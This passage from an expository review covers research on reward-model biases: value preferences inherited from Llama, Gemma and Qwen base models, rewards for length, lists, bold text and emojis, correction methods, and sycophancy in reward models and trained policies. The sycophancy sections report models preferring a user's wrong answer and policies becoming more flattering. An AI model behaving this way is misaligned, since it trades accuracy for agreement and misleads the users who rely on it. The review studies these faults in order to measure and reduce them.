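Two papers from a team based mainly at the University of Oxford suggest that the language model a reward model is built on affects what it favours, even when the training comparisons are the same. Reward models built on Meta's Llama tend to give higher scores to words about freedom and achievement than those built on Google's Gemma, which tend to favour words about relationships. The same difference appears in the base models before reward-model training.

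### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten public reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000, including word fragments, pieces of code and emoji. Scoring every token guarantees finding the highest-scoring one and doesn't require a policy to write the answers.

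Two of the ten reward models came from one developer, who trained them on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model, with 2 billion parameters, scored variants of "love" highest and also gave high scores to "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model, with 3 billion, scored "freedom" highest, and "opportunity" and "discovery" also scored high. "Freedom" is not among the twenty or so highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based model.

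The Llama-based model scored "freedom" only slightly higher than "LOVE", at 3.36 compared with 3.25. It gave lowercase "love" 2.28, so writing the word in capitals raised the score almost as much as replacing it with "freedom" did.

The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The team suspects that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of preference datasets.

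### How much the base model explains

Christian and colleagues also measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked the tokens. Whether two models shared a base model explained about 27% of the variance in this similarity when it was the only predictor.

The base model explained very little once the team added other predictors. In the best-fitting regression, the coefficient was 0.69 for closeness in RewardBench rank and 0.05 for a shared base model. The ten models are a poor sample for separating the effects of rank and base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked second, third and fifth, while the six Llama-based models had 3 to 8 billion and ranked between tenth and twentieth. Because base model, size and rank mostly vary together, the 27% may include differences that come from size or benchmark performance.

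The team also had the models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. On average, two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model's order matched that of the website's users about 65% of the time. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one Llama-based model ranked "Sports bra" first. At least three of the five that put love first were also Llama-based, so a Llama base doesn't by itself prevent that ranking.

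### Agency and communion

The team's second paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, replaces the single example with a systematic measurement. It uses a distinction from psychology between agency, which covers the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship). Psychologists have compiled and validated word lists for each.

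The researchers had the same ten reward models score 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For each model and prompt, they calculated the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which leaves a great deal of overlap. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a random result from the group with the higher average beats a random result from the other group about 61% of the time.

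The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. Llama-based models ranked communion words higher as answers to "the worst thing", and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. If the models had simply scored words such as "success" highly whatever the question, those words would have ranked higher on both kinds of prompt. Christian and colleagues had found a bias of that kind, with most of the ten models scoring common words higher than rare ones.

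A second set of word lists, for five moral concerns, gave a less clear result. The Gemma-based models ranked care words higher as the best thing and lower as the worst than the Llama-based models did, the same pattern as for communion words. But the Llama-based models ranked authority words higher both as the best thing and as the worst, and the Gemma-based models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity. Those differences may reflect the words themselves more than the values they stand for.

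The researchers also counted how many of each model's ten highest-scoring tokens belonged to each list.

| Average over the reward models in each group | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communion words in the top ten | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency words in the top ten | 0 | 2.33 |
| Average position of the communion words | 2.88 | 3.75 |
| Average position of the agency words | none present | 6.67 |

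Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, and ranked the communion words higher. They favored agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models.

The 54 prompts are also essentially two questions, one positive and one negative, worded in different ways. The wordings combine three adjectives, three phrases such as "of all time" and three ways of asking for a single word. The result therefore holds across wordings of these two questions but provides little evidence about other topics.

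### The same difference in the base models

If reward models inherit the difference, it should be visible in the language models they start from. The researchers compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Again, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher on the positive prompts, and the pattern reversed on the negative prompts.

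The makers of Llama and Gemma had already fine-tuned the instruction-following versions, which could have created the difference. But the researchers found the same difference in the versions that had only been pretrained.

They also compared the two language models in another way, by treating the difference between them as a reward model. Rearranging the formula for the trained policy to isolate the reward gives

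r(y) = (1/β) × log(p₁(y) / p₀(y)) + a constant

where p₀ and p₁ are again the probabilities before and after training, and the constant is the same for every answer to a prompt. DPO relies on the same rearrangement. The formula works for any two language models that give every answer some probability, even if neither came from the other. With Gemma as p₀ and Llama as p₁, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This is an implicit reward model, one that exists only as a comparison between two sets of probabilities.

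The raw log-ratio gives too much weight to answers that both models are very unlikely to give. Suppose the probability of "Freedom" is 5% in one model and 50% in the other, while that of a meaningless piece of code is one in a trillion and one in a billion. The log-ratio is 2.3 for "Freedom" and 6.9 for the code. The researchers therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.63 for "Freedom" and almost zero for the code.

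The researchers checked this measure on a known change by fine-tuning Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and comparing it with the original model. All ten words ranked highest on the measure.

The measure was applied to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing ever" question. Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. The researchers then compared every Gemma 2 model with seven Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size. The difference between the families is therefore unlikely to be due to one particular model or size.

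"Freedom" and "Love" are the main difference in how the two models answer this question. This finding is narrower than the suggestion in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that agency and communion may be among the largest differences between the models. The measure can't support the broader claim because, under its weighting, a token can score far from zero only if at least one model is fairly likely to give it.

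### Training on identical data

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so the researchers trained their own. They started from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same comparisons, with the same Bradley-Terry loss and settings. One dataset, from Skywork, had about 77,000 comparisons, and they took subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 from another, Unified Feedback. They saved each reward model every 1,000 steps and used each saved version to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question.

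Training on the Skywork data narrowed the gap between the two reward models but did not close it. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, and then stayed about the same for the rest of the 9,578 steps. During training, the Gemma-based model raised the rank of agency words such as "choice" and lowered that of communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model did the opposite, raising "families" and "marriages" and lowering "accuracy" and "decision".

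More data reduced the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, and the source of the data mattered little. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Many developers have that many, but two further results suggest that the problem may not be limited to small projects.

GRMs are a family of public reward models whose developers trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons. The Llama-based and Gemma-based GRMs still differed strikingly on agency and communion. The training method may explain this. It keeps the part of the base model that predicts the next token and adds a term to the training objective to preserve the model's ability to write text, which could also preserve its inherited preferences. The best-known example compares the "love" and "freedom" models, which are both GRMs, so it may exaggerate how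 much ordinary reward models differ.

A reward model built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. With the Skywork data, this preference did not shrink during training and may have grown. After about 100,000 comparisons, the Qwen-based model still differed from both of the others. The 100,000 figure therefore applies at best to one pair of base models and one pair of values.

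The differences may also have persisted because the researchers used LoRA, which keeps the base model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. Training all the weights might remove more of what a reward model inherits from its base model.

### From word scores to a trained policy

All of this evidence comes from reward model scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* predicts that the highest-scoring words will show up in policies trained on these reward models, but the researchers trained no policy. In the earlier paper, Christian and colleagues were more cautious, writing that it remains unclear how a reward model's behaviour interacts with the pretrained model and the KL penalty.

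With β at 1, the formula for the trained policy gives a rough estimate of how each reward model would change a policy that answers "Freedom" half the time and "Love" the other half. With only the first letter capitalised, the Llama-based model in the example gave "Freedom" 3.27 and "Love" 2.67, so training on it would raise "Freedom" to 64%. The Gemma-based model gave "Love" 4.28 and "Freedom" no more than about 3.86, so training on it would lower "Freedom" to 40% or less.

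Real policies are unlikely to start out evenly split. Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same base model, and the PPO results of Malik and colleagues suggest that this works better. A Llama policy may already lean towards "Freedom", and a Llama-based reward model would then push it further that way. The KL penalty wouldn't correct this, because it keeps the policy close to a starting point that already has this lean. If the policy were built from Gemma instead, a Llama-based reward model would push against its initial lean.

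It is less clear what the word scores imply for ordinary answers, because reward models learn from comparisons of full answers and a single word is an unusual input. The small Gemma-based model scored "miraculous" slightly above "miracle", although only the noun answers the question. Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers with an optimisation method. Some of the highest-scoring were statements that the question was subjective, and a policy might learn to give that answer instead of choosing between love and freedom.

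*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* treats these longer answers as preliminary evidence that the one-word findings generalise. However, the searches for two-word and three-word answers used the small Gemma-based model, so they don't show that the difference from Llama persists in longer text. Neither paper tests a practical question on which the two values conflict, such as whether a user should take a better job far from their family. Best-of-N on a few hundred such questions would test this with little compute.

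Researchers have also found that the base model still affects policies after preference training. Those policies themselves start from the base model, so the reward model may not be the cause.

### Variation without a change of base model

Reward models can disagree even when they share both their data and their base model. Any effect of using Llama instead of Gemma has to be distinguishable from this variation.

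The experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues helps show where the variation comes from. They took five copies of one language model that differed only in the pretraining seed and fine-tuned each into a reward model five times, changing only the fine-tuning seed. Reward models from the same copy agreed more than those from different copies. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, reward models from other copies scored that answer significantly lower than those from the same copy did. The same gap appeared in larger models.

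The team also ran reinforcement learning on a summarisation task and regularly had the reward models rank the policy's latest summaries. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from copies pretrained with different seeds. Preference comparisons constrain the scores of answers like those in the dataset, and the policy was moving away from such answers. Changing only the pretraining seed can therefore make reward models differ even when they are trained on the same preference data, which makes it more plausible that changing the base model produces larger differences.

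Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report large differences between reward models with even more similar set-ups. They trained ten reward models on the same roughly 50,000 comparisons, with the same settings and the same Gemma base model. The ten scores for a typical RewardBench answer had a standard deviation of about two points. The difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, which is what matters in training, also varied substantially.

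Banerjee and colleagues trained one complete reward model, froze its network, and gave it ten separate final layers that each produced a score. These layers trained for only half a pass through the data, so part of the spread may come from their random starting values. But sharing a network removes other sources of variation, so ten separately trained models could differ more.

None of these studies compares the differences between base model families with the differences between random seeds. The Oxford experiment appears to have one reward model for each combination of base model and dataset, so chance may account for part of any single gap. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, however, because the gap had the same direction with both datasets and in the public models. A better comparison would be to train several reward models from each base model with different seeds and check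 whether the families differ by more than the seeds do.

The two kinds of variation also need different remedies. Changing the seed should not consistently favour agency over communion, so averaging several reward models should cancel much of its effect. Averaging Llama-based reward models would not remove a preference inherited from Llama, because they would all share it. Results from Eisenstein and colleagues support this. In best-of-N summarisation, outputs chosen by an ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, against 87.3% for an ensemble from a single run and 85.3% for a single reward model. But no ensemble removed the biases that all its members shared.

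Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas named the wider phenomenon "model multiplicity" in 2022. It occurs when models perform about equally well on some measure but differ in their internal workings or in how they treat individual cases. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a formal version, in which two models exhibit multiplicity if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance on every performance measure and by more than a chosen tolerance on some other measure.

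Reward models A and B from the worked example fit this definition. The "love" and "freedom" models are a less clear case because they ranked 31st and 19th on RewardBench in January 2025. Whether they count depends on how large a difference in accuracy one is willing to ignore.

The definition also doesn't specify which measures count as performance. If a benchmark tested how reward models weigh freedom against love, its designers would have to decide which answer was correct, and two models that had tied would no longer tie. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* argues that its findings go beyond ordinary multiplicity because a family of base models shifts preferences in a consistent direction, while a random seed does not. A developer can therefore measure a family's bias before choosing a base model, but can see the effect of a seed only after training.

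## Length and formatting: one policy trained with two versions of a reward model

Length is easier to study than a preference for freedom over love, because a program can count the words in an answer. Besides examining reward model scores, several teams have trained the same starting policy on reward models that differ mainly in how they treat length or formatting, and compared the resulting answers.

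### How much of the improvement was length

Early papers on preference training often reported that it made answers longer, and mostly dismissed this as a quirk of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the improvement in reward score came from this added length. The team ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models for three tasks: general questions, technical questions and conversation. They grouped the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average score rose within each band, which gave the gain among answers of similar length. The rest of the gain came from a shift towards longer answers.

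| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the last row, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards an answer only for being close to a target length. OpenAI models used as judges rated the results about as highly as those of ordinary PPO. The judges may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. The longest of eight answers from the starting policy was on average longer than an answer from the length-trained policy, yet it won only 48% of comparisons on general questions and 52% on conversation. Singhal and colleagues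 suspect that the KL penalty steers the policy away from repetitive padding and towards more descriptive answers.

In the preference data, raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, in 56% to 63% of pairs. But the reward models learned little from most pairs, and in the pairs that were easy for them, raters had usually chosen the longer answer. Among answers to the same prompt, the resulting correlation between length and reward score was 0.55 to 0.72.

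For general questions, the team trained a second reward model with extra pairs in which an answer to the right question beats an answer to some other question. It was about as accurate as the original (62.5% against 61.5%). PPO with the original reward model raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens, while PPO with the second raised it to only 139. The judges had almost no preference between the two policies, choosing the one with shorter answers 49% of the time. The same extra pairs had no effect on length for technical questions and made answers longer in conversation.

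### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) extended this work to formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, 7.6% of the preferred answers contained bold text, against 4.5% of the others. In a set of comparisons judged by GPT-4, the figures were 43% and 17%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both prefer longer answers, bold text and lists, usually more strongly in GPT-4's case, and that only GPT-4 favours links and emojis.

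Better chatbots may use more formatting, so for each feature the team also built 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that feature. They gave the pairs to several preference models, including some near the top of RewardBench. A model with no preference would choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Formatted version preferred | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 87% |
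| Skywork-Critic-8B | 99% | 89% | 97% | 75% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 98% | 51% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX-8B | 96% | 69% | 15% | 65% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 78% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

The models mostly agree about bold text and differ widely on emojis, which Skywork-Critic almost always favours and FsfairX usually marks down. ArmoRM, which other researchers have used as a stand-in for the true reward, chose the bold version 98% of the time. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several other biases. It favours bold text less strongly than FsfairX does, but favours lists more strongly.

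A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from a dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the bold version 57.5% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured bold text, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 88%. The same share of pairs favouring lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

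Four of these reward models then labelled answers for DPO, always starting from the same Llama policy. One reward model had no added pairs, and the other three had added pairs favouring bold text, lists or both. All four made bold text and lists more common in the policy's answers, and the reward model with added bold pairs led to more bold text than the one with no added pairs. Even the reward model with no added pairs made lists more common, although it was almost neutral between answers that differed only in whether they used lists. The covariance rule could explain this, because answers with lists may score well for some other reason, such as being more thorough.

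In another experiment, which started with a policy that used less formatting, PPO and repeated rounds of DPO increased formatting more than a single round of DPO did. Both methods keep scoring new answers as the policy changes, so when the policy begins to use more lists, the reward model rewards those lists too.

RewardBench would hardly detect any of this, because in each of its categories, less than 2% of the pairs have bold text in only one of the two answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for formatting and one for everything else, and kept only the second. Its preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. On RewardBench pairs where formatting could not affect the result, its accuracy was within about 1.5 points of an ordinary reward model's in three categories and almost five points higher in reasoning. Deleting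 every pair with bold text or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the training data and lowered accuracy in all four categories.

### Five biases in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see whether newer ones still have such biases. Three come from Skywork's second series and were trained with the same procedure on different base models: Llama with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The Llama-based one led RewardBench 2 at the time. The fourth model, from the Allen Institute, is also based on Llama and has 8 billion parameters. The fifth, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model from 2023, is older and far less accurate.

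The length test used school maths problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a longer rewrite of the correct one that averaged 477. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer was the short version or the long one.

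The overconfidence test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and measured how much less often that answer outscored a wrong one. The sycophancy test kept only questions where the reward model gave the correct option the highest score. It then had the user suggest a wrong answer and counted how often the reward model preferred it. The answer-order test moved the correct option between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions.

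| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | User's wrong answer preferred | Spread of accuracy across positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% | 28 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% | 17 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% | 8 points |
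| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% | 11 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% | 8 points |

The last column gives the standard deviation for maths questions, where the effect of position was largest. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the standard deviation was about 5 points or less for every model except DeBERTa. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models tended to favour the first.

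The old model rewards length, while the four newer ones penalise it. The newer models' developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. But the rewritten answers are an unusual test. When the team drew 64 ordinary answers to each maths problem from a small Llama policy, the newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length. A policy that rarely writes 477-word solutions would seldom be penalised.

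In the sycophancy results, training mattered more than the base model, although each comparison rests on a single pair of models. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, which share a training procedure but have different base models, preferred the user's wrong answer 31% and 24% of the time. The Skywork and Allen Institute models that both start from Llama 3.1 8B but were trained differently did so 31% and 58% of the time. Rates also varied by subject, with Skywork-Llama-8B preferring the user's wrong answer in 51% of maths cases but only 12% of cases in a set of factual questions.

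For style, the team measured whether a reward model gives higher scores to text that resembles the writing of a particular language model. For each of ten language models, they compared the probability it assigned to an answer with the median of the other nine. Over 4,800 answers, the correlations with the reward score averaged 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the ranking of answers. The largest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and the style of Qwen2.5-7B. All five reward models, including the two built on Llama, tended to give higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B. That may be partly because Qwen2.5-7B assigns higher probabilities to good answers than some of the weaker language models do, so a small correlation need not be a bias.

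Fein and colleagues tried a simple correction for these biases. The last layer of a reward model computes the score from a long list of internal numbers. The team averaged the lists for answers with a trait and subtracted the average for answers without it, which gave them a direction that represents the trait. They then removed the part of every list that lay along this direction before the last layer computed the score.

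The correction worked well for length and hedging. The Allen Institute model preferred the long correct answer 76% of the time, up from 56%, and the average loss from hedging fell from 23 points to about zero. DeBERTa dropped from 84% to 47% on the long answers, so its apparent skill on them had come from their length. The effect of answer order shrank in some models. Applying the corrections for length, hedging and order together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point.

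The correction did not work for sycophancy. On one set of questions, it cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the user's wrong answer from 37% to 16%. But on questions the reward model had got wrong by itself, it also cut agreement with users who were right, from 57% to 17%. The direction the team removed seems to represent agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right. The team judged style too entangled with content to correct this way.

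Fein and colleagues tested the length correction with best-of-N, without training a policy. The average accuracy of the selected maths answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

### Editing the final layer

The controlled experiment in *BiasReducer*, which changes only the reward model's last layer, shows what a policy learns from a reward model before and after such a correction. The last layer multiplies each internal number by a weight and adds up the results, so the reward is

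r = w · h + b

where h is the list of internal numbers, w the list of weights and b a constant.

The first step in editing the weights is to find out how the internal numbers reflect seven traits: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. A small additional network learns this from about 54,000 comparisons and from answers that someone has deliberately rewritten to have more or less of a trait. For each trait, the method then calculates a list C, the covariance of every internal number with the trait. The new weights are

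w′ = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

Setting λ to 1 removes the linear relationship between the score and the learned measure of the trait. Smaller values remove only part of it, and larger values reverse it. The method uses the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than two percentage points.

The limit on lost accuracy matters because a trait may correlate with quality. Suppose a reward model has only two internal numbers, one for length and one for correctness, with weights of 2 and 3. If longer answers also tend to be more correct, C might be (2, 1). Setting λ to 1 then changes the weights to −0.8 and 1.6, so the reward model penalizes length and gives correctness about half its previous weight.

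The team applied the method to RM-Mistral-7B, a public reward model, and combined edits for up to four traits. They trained two small policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena, once with the reward model's original last layer and once with the edited one. After 80 rounds of training, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated quality from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore length and formatting, and separately marked answers that were unnecessarily verbose or sycophantic.

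| Policy | Reward model | Words | Quality | Unnecessarily verbose | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 274 | 4.24 | 53% | 6% |
| | Original | 331 | 4.29 | 74% | 8% |
| | Edited | 285 | 4.53 | 58% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 301 | 3.85 | 66% | 6% |
| | Original | 318 | 4.02 | 70% | 11% |
| | Edited | 291 | 4.01 | 55% | 3% |

Training with the original reward model made Qwen's answers 57 words longer on average, while the edited one made them 11 words longer. Llama's answers grew by 17 words with the original and shrank by 10 with the edited version. The judge rated quality the same or slightly higher with the edit, so the extra words had not improved the ratings. GRPO divides the scores by their spread, so the edit can't have worked just by making all the scores smaller.

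Best-of-N sampling gave a similar result. With 16 to 256 candidate answers per prompt, the edited reward model selected answers 25 to 45 words shorter than those the original selected from the same candidates, and the quality was similar.

The sycophancy figures are weaker evidence. Out of 100 prompts, the comparison is 8 sycophantic answers against 4 for Qwen and 11 against 3 for Llama, and *BiasReducer* gives no error bars. The difference was in the same direction for both policies, and the original reward model raised sycophancy above its starting level in each. But the prompts were ordinary requests, few of which would encourage flattery. The edits also covered several traits at once, so the experiment doesn't show which edits reduced sycophancy or length.

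All of this training used one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, which had the lowest accuracy of the five the team edited on two of the three tests for superficial preferences. Editing a less biased model would probably change a policy less. Both policies were small, and a single AI model did all the judging. Larger policies or human judges might give different results.

Editing the reward model lowered its accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons by at most two points, but greatly raised its accuracy on tests for superficial preferences.

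| Accuracy of RM-Mistral-7B | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 45% | 55% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 20% | 56% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 63% | 77% |

Arena-StyleConflict consists of 1,000 pairs in which one answer was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting, but the human rater chose the other answer. A program that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. The rise from 20% to 56% is therefore mostly another measurement of the change in the reward model's preference for length and formatting, and is little evidence of whether it became better at judging the quality of answers.

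### When a preference for length is a fault

Rewarding length can be legitimate, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, because a longer answer may contain more information. People often prefer longer answers. In the Chatbot Arena data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. To that extent, a reward model that scores longer answers higher is predicting users' preferences correctly.

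A reward model is most clearly at fault when its preference for long or short answers makes it score a wrong answer above a right one. Fein and colleagues use this standard, which allows length to affect scores as long as it doesn't decide between a correct answer and an incorrect one. By this standard, the Allen Institute model, which penalises long correct answers, is as faulty as one that rewards padding. The standard requires questions with a known answer, so it is little help in judging replies to a request for advice about a difficult colleague.

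Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on data in which the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. On technical questions, the resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and AI judges preferred them 57% of the time. In conversation, the same change shortened the average answer from 94 tokens to 82, and the judges preferred the new answers only 44% of the time. The extra length made the technical answers worse but apparently improved the conversational ones, so a fixed penalty for length would have helped one group of users at the expense of the other.

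Even this test depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 rated more than half of the answers as unnecessarily verbose before any training with the reward model, but a student new to a subject might want the explanations it counted as filler. The developer has to decide how much detail a typical user should get. A reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes length would leave the amount of detail roughly where the starting policy had it.

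## Sycophancy: public reward models and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It is harder to measure than length, because users are often right and a good answer will then agree with them. Researchers therefore usually have the user state something false, or express an opinion that shouldn't affect the answer, and check whether the answer agrees with it. Several teams have tested reward models this way. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after the model became noticeably sycophantic, and it partly blamed a reward it had added.

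### Human raters and the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether human preferences contribute to sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

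The team next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which was trained partly on the same data. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared three kinds of answer to a user who held one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The agreeing answer scored higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored lower than the explained correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

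These figures come from a deliberately difficult test. The bare corrections gave no reasons, so they may have lost partly for being unhelpful. Each agreeing answer was the one an earlier reward model rated highest out of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who compared the agreeing answers with the explained corrections tended to prefer the corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

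To see how much a different reward model would help, Sharma and colleagues changed this one's scores without retraining it. They placed a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. The original and modified versions then each picked the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. The original version consistently picked more sycophantic answers than the modified one.

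The ordinary version did reduce some kinds of sycophancy. Compared with no selection at all, it made the answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author of a poem. The steered version reduced both more.

A harder test used 4,096 answers per misconception from a policy instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model still picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. Even a perfect selector would have done so about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. The reward model therefore picked a sycophantic answer over an available truthful one in about half of the cases.

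Some forms of sycophancy also increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) similarly find that three open models were on average about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as at the end of training.

### How often public reward models score agreement higher

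Shapira and colleagues, whose theorems predict when training will increase agreement with the user, also measured how often public reward models favour it. They used factual questions from the test set that Sharma's team built. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

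For each prompt, the team told a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user's position and 64 that were accurate and corrected the user. They scored all 128 with a reward model and compared the two averages. The agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer. The corrections generally scored higher on the rest, so these reward models usually favoured accuracy.

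Shapira and colleagues used three reward models, all trained on human comparisons: DeBERTa-v3 with about 0.4 billion parameters, an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion, and Beaver with 7 billion. The share of prompts on which agreement scored higher was similar for all three, despite their different sizes and architectures, so choosing the largest would not have reduced it. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy differed much more, though on a different kind of test. Two reward models with the same share may also favour agreement on different prompts.

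The 30 to 40% figure is a rough estimate. An instruction to support the user probably makes an answer more encouraging and less hedged as well as more agreeable, and the team did not control for length or tone, so part of the gap may come from those differences. Also, not every prompt contained a false belief. In one of the team's examples, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue.

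The more important test was whether these gaps predict what happens when a developer uses the reward model. The team divided the prompts into those where the reward model had scored agreement higher and those where it had scored correction higher. They then ran best-of-N with a separate policy, a Llama 3 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. As N increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the second. The gaps came from answers that another model had been instructed to write, so this result shows that they carry over to answers a policy gives without such instructions.

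The same reward model can increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others, and an overall average could hide both effects. The team also found that a public PPO-trained version of the same policy was more sycophantic than the original. This comparison covers only one pair of policies and doesn't show what training on any of the three reward models would do.

### Two reward models with opposite effects

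Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, give a clearer example of why the choice of reward model matters. They asked one policy, OpenChat-3.5, to comment on poems that the user said they liked, said they disliked, or gave no opinion on. GPT-4 judged whether the comments were more positive than when the user gave no opinion.

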